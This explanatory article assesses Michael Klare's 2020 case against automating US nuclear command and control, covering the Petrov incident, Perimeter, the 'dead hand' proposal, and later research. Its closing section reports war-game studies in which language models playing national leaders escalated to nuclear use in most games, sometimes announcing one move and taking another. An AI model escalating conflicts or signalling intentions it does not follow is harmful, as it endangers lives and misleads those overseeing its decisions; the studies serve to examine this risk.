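# Michael Klare's Case Against Automating Nuclear Command and Control

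## Nuclear command systems and the 2019 dispute over an American "dead hand"

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, communication links, command posts and procedures that warn a country's leaders of a nuclear attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have handled parts of this work since the 1960s. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) can sift sensor data and propose responses, strategists, military officers and arms-control analysts disagree about how much more of the work computers should handle.

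Michael Klare is professor emeritus of peace and world security studies at Hampshire College and a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, which publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, the fourth article in his "Arms Control Tomorrow" series for that journal, Klare (2020) warned that machines would come to do most of the work leading up to a launch decision, even if a person still made the decision. (Skynet is the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.) He was responding to a proposal from the year before.

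### From detection to launch

Most public information about NC3 concerns the United States, whose network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A response to an attack would begin with infrared satellites detecting a missile launch and ground radars tracking the missile as it approaches. Someone must then judge whether the signal is real. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American rule is to use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a single fault or odd natural event is less likely to produce false readings in both.

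If the sensors show an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president can then choose a prepared plan from a book in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, or ask for an alternative if time allows. The president uses codes on a personal card to prove who is giving the order. Advisers can argue against the order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it, and missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an authority on nuclear command, estimated that land-based missiles would launch in about two minutes and submarine missiles in about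 fifteen.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Mechanical and administrative steps take up part of that time, so analysts estimate that a president who wanted to launch before the attack landed would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and decide. The president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea may well survive. The Congressional Research Service thinks prompt launch may no longer dominate American plans as it perhaps did in the Cold War.

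In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe China's nuclear command network as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised, with command hubs close to the political capitals.

### Three jobs for a machine

Automation entered NC3 long before modern AI. In an article carried by Air University, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin trace it to the 1960s, when both superpowers began to automate threat detection, logistical planning, message traffic and weapon guidance. American leaders were unwilling to automate higher-level assessments or the launch decision. Early-warning software has mostly followed fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how a program identifies a launch and its trajectory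 from sensor data and passes the result to human operators, who check it. Planners preferred such programs because the same input always gives the same output and engineers can verify the reasoning.

People who argue about "AI in nuclear command" often have different jobs in mind, and there are three that a machine might do. In early warning, software judges from sensor readings whether an attack is under way. It can give a false positive, warning of an attack that is not happening, or a false negative, failing to warn of a real one. In decision support, software summarises the situation or proposes responses, and a person decides. Launch delegation gives the machine authority to order or carry out a strike without a new human decision. Saltini and colleagues stress that these jobs, though conceptually separate, are closely linked in practice. Decision-support software relies on the warning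 system's output, so an error in the warning can carry over into the decision support.

With a human "in the loop", an action cannot proceed until a person approves it, whereas with a human "on the loop", it proceeds unless a person stops it. The difference may not matter much when there are a few hours to decide, but if there are four minutes and the telephone line is dead, a lack of response means no launch under the first rule and a launch under the second. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) noted that the Pentagon's standard term for AI and weapons had shifted from "in" to "on", partly because fields such as cyber defence need responses faster than a person can give, although a human was still to make the final decision to use lethal force. The looser phrase has since appeared in discussions of nuclear weapons too. According to The War Zone's *How The Military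 Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials stress that humans must be "in or at least on the loop".

### Petrov and Perimeter

Two Soviet cases come up again and again in this debate, and the popular version of each is somewhat wrong.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the incident from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. A computer signalled a missile launch from US territory and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to raise a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch,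 and Petrov told the command centre above his that he judged the alarm false.

He had several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and that a real American first strike would involve more than five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only the previous December and was known to give false alarms. According to Physics Today, the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. He also cited "a funny feeling in my gut", as quoted by RFE/RL. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the alarm, and the software should have filtered it out.

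Podvig's evidence does not support Klare's claims that Petrov waited before informing his superiors and that he thereby averted a possible nuclear exchange. The original alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, so Petrov was correcting a warning his superiors already had. They would probably have recognised it as false without him. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had also built its procedures around retaliating after an attack had landed. On a warning alone, its leaders were likely to do no more than issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.

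Petrov's case still supports a more modest lesson about warning, because he considered things that the satellite data did not contain, such as what a sensible attacker would do and how far to trust the equipment. Other officers did the same. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces, and all but one of them recognised the mistake. The machines' poor reputation helped, though. An officer whose warning system had hardly ever been wrong would have had less reason to doubt it.

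Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) later explained the launches as a rehearsal for a scheme that would fire thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

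The accounts mostly agree on what triggered the system. The leadership had to activate it beforehand, in Podvig's version through the preliminary command. A reserve command post then had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Only then would command rockets take off and transmit the launch order directly to the missile silos.

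The dispute is about who, if anyone, launched the rockets. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes three officers in a deep bunker. Klare also says the system alerted launch officers, who could then retaliate without further word from Moscow. RAND, an American research institute, calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which could describe either a crewed bunker or an empty one. Podvig concedes that it is unknown how much freedom the operators had. But he cites Soviet documents from the 1980s in which officials discuss a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a period of threat and announced to the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated that way. If so, Perimeter passed the launch decision down to a few surviving officers, and Blair's doomsday machine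 remained a proposal.

### "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'"

Lowther and McGiffin both taught or ran courses on nuclear strategy for the US Air Force. The defence website War on the Rocks published their article on 16 August 2019, and its title borrowed the Soviet system's nickname.

They argued first that deterrence holds only while an adversary believes that the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out. Each step takes time, and the available time had been shrinking since the 1950s, when Soviet bombers would have needed hours to arrive. Missiles cut that to 30 minutes, or 15 if launched from a submarine. A RAND engineer they quote estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, so radar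 may not detect them, and an attacker could use them first against the NC3 network. The president might then get no warning, or be unable to act on one. The government's plan to replace old bombers, missiles and radios with new ones would not solve this problem.

They considered three remedies other than automation. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first if intelligence indicated that an attack was coming, a policy they called antithetical to American values. Or it could station fast missiles near its adversaries' borders so that every side faced the same pressure and had a motive to negotiate, but this plan would fail if even one nuclear power stayed out of the talks.

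The fourth remedy was for the president to decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. An AI-based system would then detect an attack, pick the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces. This proposal has more merit than its critics usually acknowledge. The president would still choose, but with advisers and time to think, rather than in the few minutes available under the present arrangement. An adversary would also gain much less from killing the president or paralysing the chain of command.

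The drawback of Lowther and McGiffin's system is what could trigger it. They said openly that it would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. As Field observed, it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation. Perimeter required explosions on the ground, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The sunlight on clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm could not have set off Perimeter, but a system acting on warning data might have taken the five reported missiles for real ones.

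Lowther and McGiffin also hedged more than their title suggests. They wrote that AI is no panacea and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as one learned the board game Go. They thought AI was best suited to helping people detect an attack and decide which planned option fits. This decision support was much less than the delegation they had described a few paragraphs earlier, and they expected it to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They mainly wanted the country to stop planning as though it still had the old half-hour, whichever remedy it chose.

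Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Field three objections. The first was automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. A future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the computer, or there might be no such officer. The second was that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so an early-warning algorithm would have to train entirely on simulated data. Third, he challenged the proposal's premise, arguing that a country whose forces can survive a first strike can tolerate faster missiles because it can always retaliate afterwards.

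Lowther and McGiffin answered the third point by saying that a second strike means a first one has already landed. They could add that surviving submarines are of little use if nobody survives to give the order. This is a serious worry, but it concerns the leadership and its communications more than the speed of decision. Sturdier communication links or passing authority to surviving officers would also address it. The case for an algorithm is strongest if one thinks the United States must respond before the first warhead arrives.

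### The general's reply

The best-known official response came in September 2019 from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office for bringing AI into the armed forces. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) recalls hearing Shanahan speak for half an hour about the military benefits of AI at a Georgetown University conference, then asking him whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that the Pentagon had no stronger proponent of AI than himself, "but there is one area where I pause", and that this was it. Breaking Defense reported that Shanahan had also read the War on the Rocks article and that his immediate answer to its title was "No. We do not."

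Shanahan gave two reasons for caution. He called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision", which would rule out delegating it however good the software became. He also said the technology was immature and needed a lot of time for testing, an objection that weakens as the technology improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) relied on the first reason. He expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national-security tasks but still wants humans to make the launch decision. By then he thought automated launch was easier to prohibit, and he worried more about AI in intelligence and conventional systems that might shape a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing it.

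His refusal in 2019 was narrower than it may have seemed. His centre had no part in the NC3 modernisation then beginning. Rejecting the dead hand also did not settle how much of the warning and decision support machines should take over, which is mostly what Klare's article addressed seven months later.

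## Klare's 2020 argument, step by step

Klare granted early in the article that no Pentagon plan looked much like Skynet. He was worried about something more gradual. His case comes down to four premises and a conclusion, though he did not set it out this way:

1. The United States is rebuilding its entire NC3 system.
2. Faster weapons and a flood of sensor data make automation attractive to the people doing the rebuilding.
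3. The Pentagon is developing an automated command network for conventional forces and intends to connect it to NC3.
4. Russia and China are moving in the same direction.
5. So machines will do most of the work of assessing the enemy and narrowing the possible responses, even if a person gives the final order.

### What the Pentagon was buying

The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020) confirms the spending. It lists a request of $28.9 billion for nuclear modernisation, including $7 billion for NC3, more than for any single weapon in the programme. Analysts differ on what counts as NC3, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Budget Skyrockets* counted only $4.2 billion for it in the same request.

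Klare also gave $77 billion as the cost of modernising NC3 over ten years. The figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* (2019), where it covers operating and maintaining the command, communications and early-warning systems as well as modernising them. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the equivalent total at $154 billion, including $79 billion for modernisation. Klare therefore overstated the cost of modernisation in 2020, but planned spending on it has since grown to about the amount he gave. The Pentagon wants $20.2 billion for NC3 in fiscal 2027 alone, according to the War Department's *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members, Modernization* (2026).

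These sums show that the rebuilding is real, but they show little about automation. The overhaul plan came from the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which lists seven initiatives: protecting NC3 against attacks in space, protecting it against cyberattacks, improving warning, upgrading command posts and communication links, advancing decision support, integrating nuclear with non-nuclear planning, and reforming the system's management. Klare acknowledged that automation is not on the list. He explained that existing equipment such as launch-detection radar was already automated, while many of the proposed tools were still at an early stage of development.

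Decision support is the item closest to Klare's concern, and his account of it goes well beyond the review's wording. He described algorithms that would assess an enemy's intentions and devise countermoves. The Department of Defense wrote only of new technologies for "information display and data analysis" to help the president and senior leaders. That could mean a clearer map on a screen or a program that ranks options for retaliation, so the wording allows for what Klare feared without committing anyone to it.

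### Speed and overload

Klare argues that half an hour of warning kept the false alarms of the Cold War from causing a catastrophe, and that newer missiles are removing that time. Some are hypersonic, may carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and can arrive in as little as five minutes. Their likely targets include air-defence radars and command posts. A defender would have to work out almost at once whether the warhead was nuclear, while perhaps losing equipment that could help it do so. Cyberattacks are even faster and could cut off the defender's information completely.

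At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 500 kilometres in five minutes, so the five-minute figure applies mostly to a radar station or headquarters near the front in a regional war. A president in Washington would have so little time only if the missile were launched from near the coast. A president is more likely to face an ambiguous report that conventional missiles have hit a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. In his 2023 report, Klare calls this reliance of conventional and nuclear forces on the same warning and communication links "entanglement", a term from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

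Automation also appeals because satellites, radars and aircraft send commanders more data than they can absorb. In Klare's summary, advocates say AI could sift the data, flag what matters, separate false warnings from real ones and then offer a menu of responses. Lowther and McGiffin had gone further and suggested letting the machine carry out the response as well. Klare did not dispute that commanders are short of time and overloaded with data. His objection must therefore be that automation would make their position worse, which depends on the dangers he lists later.

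### Joining nuclear and conventional networks

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's project to link the sensors and forces of all the armed services through shared data. Klare expected it to start with "data fusion", software that condenses readings from many sensors into short summaries. Later it would add algorithms that narrow the possible responses and recommend the best. He thought nuclear commanders would get the same tools, because the Pentagon meant to merge JADC2 with nuclear command and control over time.

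Klare's main evidence was an interview with General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of Strategic Command. In Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020), the interviewer asked Hyten whether NC3 would inform JADC2 or the other way round. "Yes. The answer is yes," he replied, adding that the two were "intertwined". He said NC3 would operate in significant elements of JADC2 but also partly outside it, because of "the unique nature of the nuclear business".

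Klare wrote that Hyten's statement, "stripped of jargon and acronyms," meant that the automated systems would provide a model for NC3, become part of it, or both. This goes beyond what Hyten said. He talked about an interface between the two systems, and the rest of the Breaking Defense article concerns shared networks and a data library that users would access according to their security clearance. Hyten did not mention software that recommends a nuclear response.

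The interview better supports Klare's narrower worry that reports from a conventional battle could pass automatically into the nuclear warning system, change its estimate of the threat and lead to a higher state of alert. Breaking Defense reported that data from the missile-warning satellites had mostly been kept separate from conventional data, and that Hyten said this would change. The 2018 review also called on American forces to get better at integrating nuclear and non-nuclear operations, a passage that would have helped Klare's case.

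Klare's 2023 report notes that Admiral Chas Richard, a later head of Strategic Command, likewise told senators in March 2022 that NC3 and JADC2 "have to be overlapped to a great extent". The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) still lists alignment with JADC2, now called Combined JADC2, among the bureaucratic challenges facing NC3 modernisation.

Klare had less evidence about Russia and China. For Russia, he cited media accounts that Perimeter still existed and used some form of AI. He also cited a command centre opened in Moscow in 2014 to gather information on enemy moves and guide senior officers. For China, he had little more than a study of what its strategists had written about AI in warfare. By 2023 he could add research by Fiona Cunningham, then at Stanford University, who found that China began automating command of its nuclear missile force in the late 1990s.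 By the early 2000s the force had a system for transmitting orders, combining intelligence and monitoring launches, although China generally lagged behind the United States. Klare also quoted Vladimir Putin telling officials in 2020 that all Russian command posts could receive updates in real time. Klare took this to suggest heavy reliance on AI, but Putin could equally have been describing a fast conventional computer network.

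Klare's conclusion is therefore a forecast, and some of the steps towards it are better supported than others. The Pentagon was rebuilding NC3 and wanted more data to move between conventional and nuclear systems, and commanders faced pressure to decide faster. These facts don't establish that machines would "largely" assess the enemy and narrow the options. That would happen only if the decision-support tools that Klare called immature matured and nuclear commanders adopted them.

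### How automation could go wrong

Some of the dangers Klare describes come from the way machine learning works. A program trained on large amounts of data learns to detect patterns in the data and picks up any biases they contain. It may do very well at a task such as recognising faces and then fail for reasons nobody can explain. An adversary can also "spoof" it by supplying inputs it will misread.

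Hacking is an older problem. *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes* (Klare 2019) attributes the vulnerability to how governments assemble nuclear command systems. They combine devices and operating systems of different ages, patch them repeatedly, buy components that may have been tampered with before delivery, and run everything on a civilian power grid. Malicious software in such a system might do harm without ever running. Leaders who believed that an enemy had infected their early-warning network might distrust its readings in a crisis, fear the worst and launch before they lost their weapons. This danger is the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust computers too much, so a remedy that only taught officers to be suspicious of computers could make it worse.

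Klare also argued that machines cannot judge intent or context. If an enemy suddenly moves troops, a human analyst can use their sense of the political situation to judge whether the enemy is preparing an attack or carrying out a routine rotation, as Petrov did with a different kind of warning. A machine, he wrote, "may tend to assume the worst". He offered no evidence for this. How readily a program raises an alarm depends on its training and on the threshold its designers choose, which they could set to err in either direction. The stronger part of his point is that sensors don't capture much of what a good analyst knows about a crisis.

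Klare also pointed to the lack of real data, as Horowitz had, and added that war games and simulations do not reliably predict what leaders would do. The objection is weaker for warning software, which can learn from real launches in missile tests. Software that recommends options would need records of the signs that precede a surprise nuclear attack and of how an adversary responds to different forms of retaliation, and nobody has such records.

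Automation bias matters most when a decision is urgent. Klare imagined a president who hears that sensors show an attack, sees that the computer advises retaliation, and accepts the advice without considering alternatives. According to a 2018 RAND study he quoted, commanders would probably come to rate an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. The president's full legal authority over the launch would not reduce the danger.

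His last scenario, the "flash war", is named after stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse in minutes. If the United States, Russia and China each automated NC3 without telling the others how, one country's system could misread an adversary's move as the start of an attack, and other computers could order preparations for retaliation. The adversary's system would detect those preparations, treat them as confirmation and order its own, and the cycle would repeat. For this to happen at machine speed, the computers must be authorized to change the readiness of forces by themselves. If an officer has to approve each step, the cycle slows down, though the officers might still approve every step. A flash war therefore requires more delegation than Klare himself forecasts, since he expects machines to assess and advise while people give the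 orders.

### A false-alarm calculation

A calculation shows why even a very accurate warning system can be a poor guide to action. The figures are this reference's own assumptions and do not describe any real system. Suppose the system assesses whether an attack is under way ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. It detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false positive once in 10,000 assessments. The probability of an attack in any one year is 1 in 10,000.

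The expected number of false alarms is 3,650 × 1/10,000 = 0.365 a year, or one every two years and nine months. The expected number of real alarms is 1/10,000 × 0.99 = 0.000099 a year. That is about 3,700 false alarms for each real one.

Now suppose that an alarm counts as valid only if a second sensor of the same quality agrees, and that the two sensors' errors are fully independent. The pair will then give a false positive in only one assessment in 100 million and will detect about 98% of attacks.

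| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Real alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.365 | 0.000099 | 0.03% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.0000365 | 0.000098 | 73% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false positives | 0.0037 | 0.000098 | 2.6% |

The first row supports Klare. Attacks are so rare that almost all alarms would be false, even from a system that an officer might trust because it is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 when nothing is happening. No plausible improvement to a single sensor would fully make up for this rarity. Even with two sensors, more than one alarm in four is false, which is far too many for an automatic launch.

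Advocates of better warning can cite the second row, where adding another instrument is enough to raise the figure from 0.03% to 73%. False alarms now occur about once in 27,000 years, but the chance of missing a real attack rises slightly, from 1% to about 2%. The American rule of seeking confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar is based on the same reasoning.

The benefit depends on the sensors' errors being independent, as the last row shows. Sunlight on clouds might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar. But if engineers trained the software behind both on the same simulated attacks, an event missing from the simulations could cause false alarms in both at once. If the two share only one false positive in a hundred, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 73% to under 3%. The shortage of real data makes shared errors more likely, since the designers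 of both programs might have to rely on similar simulations. Data fusion could cause a related problem if commanders saw only the combined result and could not tell whether the sensors had agreed.

The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the assumed chance of an attack, which no sensor can measure. In a year so tense that this chance was 1 in 100, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about once in 38 times, while an alarm from two independent sensors would be real more than 99% of the time. An analyst who reads the political situation is in effect estimating this chance, which gives Klare's point about context a precise meaning. However, an analyst who overestimates the danger will also be too ready to believe a false alarm.

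### The remedies and "ultimate control"

Klare proposed fairly modest precautions. Military officials had already promised rigorous testing of new AI applications. He wanted Congress to oversee the work more actively and to question whether proposed innovations were worthwhile. He also wanted the United States, Russia and China to discuss the risks of automating NC3 and the technical steps that might prevent an accidental war, either in separate meetings or as part of the irregular American-Russian talks on strategic stability. (Strategic stability means that no nuclear power expects to gain from launching the first strike in a crisis or from enlarging its arsenal.)

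Testing would catch some malfunctions, but it cannot make up for the missing data, because the tests would also be simulations. Talks are best suited to preventing a flash war, since much of that danger comes from each country not knowing what the others have built. Congress could in principle block any part of the programme, but Klare gave it no standard for deciding which parts to block.

The article ends with a principle about nuclear weapons: "humans, not machines, must exercise ultimate control over their use." Few people in the dispute would disagree. Even Lowther and McGiffin could say that the president in their proposal exercises ultimate control by choosing the responses in advance. More importantly, the principle does not address the problem that Klare spent the article describing. If a president with six minutes to decide sees one computer-written summary of the attack and picks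 one of three computer-selected responses, the principle is satisfied because a human made the decision. But machines have still assessed the enemy and narrowed the options, as Klare predicted.

To address the problem Klare identifies, a rule would have to govern what happens before the president orders a launch. It might require that officers can examine each sensor's readings separately, that a human staff prepares its own assessment, or that the president's options always include waiting. Klare could reply that "ultimate" control means informed control and already includes such safeguards, but he did not define the term.

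### Klare's later versions

Eight months later, Klare (2020) proposed a stronger remedy in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*. The first step would be to make policymakers aware of the risks. Scientists and arms-control experts from the rival countries would then meet unofficially, and former officials and government advisers would join them later. Official talks, unilateral restraint and non-binding pledges would follow, and eventually binding agreements. He saw no prospect of a single treaty covering everything from hypersonic missiles to software.

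The binding measures he wanted included "strict limitations" on automated decision-support systems able "to inform or initiate major battlefield decisions". The word "inform" covers software that only advises, which the April principle did not. But the only requirement he named was that humans exercise ultimate control over such systems, and he had left that phrase undefined in April. He was more specific about a pledge not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. He borrowed Acton's argument that inspectors could not verify such a pledge in the usual way, but each country could detect an intrusion and retaliate.

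Chapter 5 of the 2023 report expands the April article but reverses one of its sentences. In 2020 Klare wrote that the 2018 review and the budget documents "do not identify increased automation as a specific objective". In the 2023 version, the review "did identify" automation as one. The later text has probably lost a "not", because the next sentence in both versions begins "That is so, in part, because automation is already built into" many existing systems. That is a reason for the review to leave automation out, and it makes little sense as a reason to include it. The 2020 wording also matches the review's own list of initiatives.

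The 2023 chapter has a better example of machines narrowing the options than any in the original. In a September 2020 test of the Air Force's contribution to JADC2, AI-powered processors interpreted sensor data, selected responses and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. The Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, said that people passing messages to one another could not have done it. The test showed the whole sequence working, though in conventional air defence, where a mistake does far less harm than in a nuclear strike.

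Klare also took up proposals from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the White House in 2021. The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a conflict from escalating automatically in certain situations unless a human intervened. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security made a similar proposal based on the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices move too fast. These devices address the risk of a flash war by interrupting the exchange between machines, but they would not help if a president trusted a mistaken summary.

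The 2023 report is uneven on decision support. In its executive summary, Klare asks officials from the three countries to consider limits on any automated decision-making device with ties to nuclear command. He ends Chapter 5 by calling for "ultimate control over nuclear-launch systems", much as he did in the 2020 article. By then the official American-Russian channel for discussing either proposal had closed, because President Biden had suspended the stability talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

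## How research since 2020 bears on Klare's warnings

Klare drew on a small literature. His point that commanders would come to trust software came from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn. Geist and Lohn also worried that AI might help one country find the missiles and submarines that another needs for retaliation, a risk Klare's article discusses only briefly. Such a capability could frighten a government into a more dangerous posture even if it kept computers out of its own launch procedures.

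Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), Klare's other main source, were more hopeful about automation than he was. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, they thought well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warned that automated systems are brittle, meaning they work well in predictable settings and badly in new ones.

They differed from Klare about who would take the risk. They doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would be early to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations. They thought the most likely adopters were countries that feared losing their forces in a first strike, or regimes that feared a coup and wanted a few trusted people to control the weapons. By that reasoning, the United States, the main subject of Klare's article, has less reason to automate than most nuclear powers because its submarines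 at sea would probably survive a first strike.

Two months after Klare's article, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies arms and conflict, published a report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues. They shared Klare's fear that hasty adoption of AI could lead to accidental escalation, according to SIPRI's announcement, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*. But Lora Saalman, a co-author, thought AI was unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use and said that regional tensions and misread signals also had to be considered. The group proposed that nuclear powers work together on AI safety problems and agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces, which is more definite than "ultimate control".

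SIPRI (2024) returned to the subject in a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh that covered much more than NC3. The US Navy and a Pentagon technology office had taken only a year to fit underwater drones with commercial machine learning for detecting threats. Australia, Britain and the United States were studying how AI could speed up the analysis of sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and China had invested in an underwater drone for hunting submarines. This matters to Klare's argument because surviving submarines are a large part of why a president can wait before launching. A government that stopped trusting its submarines to survive would feel more pressure to launch on warning, even if its command system had not changed. Horowitz and his co-authors had cautioned, however, that a disarming strike would require tracking such targets in real time.

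Chernavskikh also gave reasons why adoption might be slower than Klare expected. Advanced models could give wrong answers confidently, nobody could fully trace their reasoning, and they were hard to connect to old military equipment. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw the lack of transparency and robustness as a major constraint on using AI in the country's missile forces, and Chinese experts had similar worries about their own military. Klare's evidence that Russia and China were interested in AI therefore does not show that they trusted it with nuclear work.

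Some of these obstacles have shrunk since 2024 as models have become much more capable, but data from real nuclear crises is still just as scarce. Governments also keep their nuclear red lines vague on purpose, and better software cannot infer what a leader has not yet decided.

### Time to decide

On 10 May 2025, during four days of fighting, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, later said that Pakistan's armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

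The estimate is plausible, although it comes from a politician who had reason to make the Indian strike sound reckless. A BrahMos covers roughly a kilometre a second, so the estimate implies that Pakistan identified the missile when it was 30 to 45 kilometres away. Klare was therefore right that warning times could become extremely short. In this case, though, the short distances mattered more than the new weapons he emphasised, since the BrahMos is supersonic but not hypersonic. The strike also fits his concern about conventional attacks that land close to nuclear command posts.

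The missile incident in Pakistan is weaker evidence about automation. Better software might have spotted the missile sooner, but a radar track shows where a missile is going, not what it carries. Pakistan could wait for the impact to find out. An automatic system programmed to respond before impact would have had to do so without that information.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection and making retaliatory forces more resilient. If early-warning software takes one minute to do an analysis that used to take three, the president could have two more minutes to think. This answers Klare's worry about speed, as long as commanders don't use the saved time to act sooner.

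Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI might resolve conflicts between sensors faster but might also, in some circumstances, produce more false indications of attack. How much a false indication matters depends on a country's forces. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on warning. A country that gave up its silo missiles would no longer have that reason to launch quickly, whatever software it used. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

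### Judgement in simulated crises

Klare's claim that machines cannot weigh context was about the systems of 2020, which mostly followed fixed rules or recognised patterns in one kind of data. Today's language models can read an account of troop movements, past promises and a rival leader's temperament, and discuss what the rival probably intends, so his claim, taken literally, is out of date. It is less clear how good the models' judgement is, and researchers have begun to examine it by having them play national leaders in war games.

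Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two early studies of language models in conflict scenarios. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

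Kenneth Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over allies, resources or the survival of a regime.

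On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and notified only the side that had made the move.

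At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level, and the average error in its forecasts of the opponent's moves.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 points too aggressive |
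| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 55 points too aggressive |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 43 points too peaceful |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lower choice that was already extreme.

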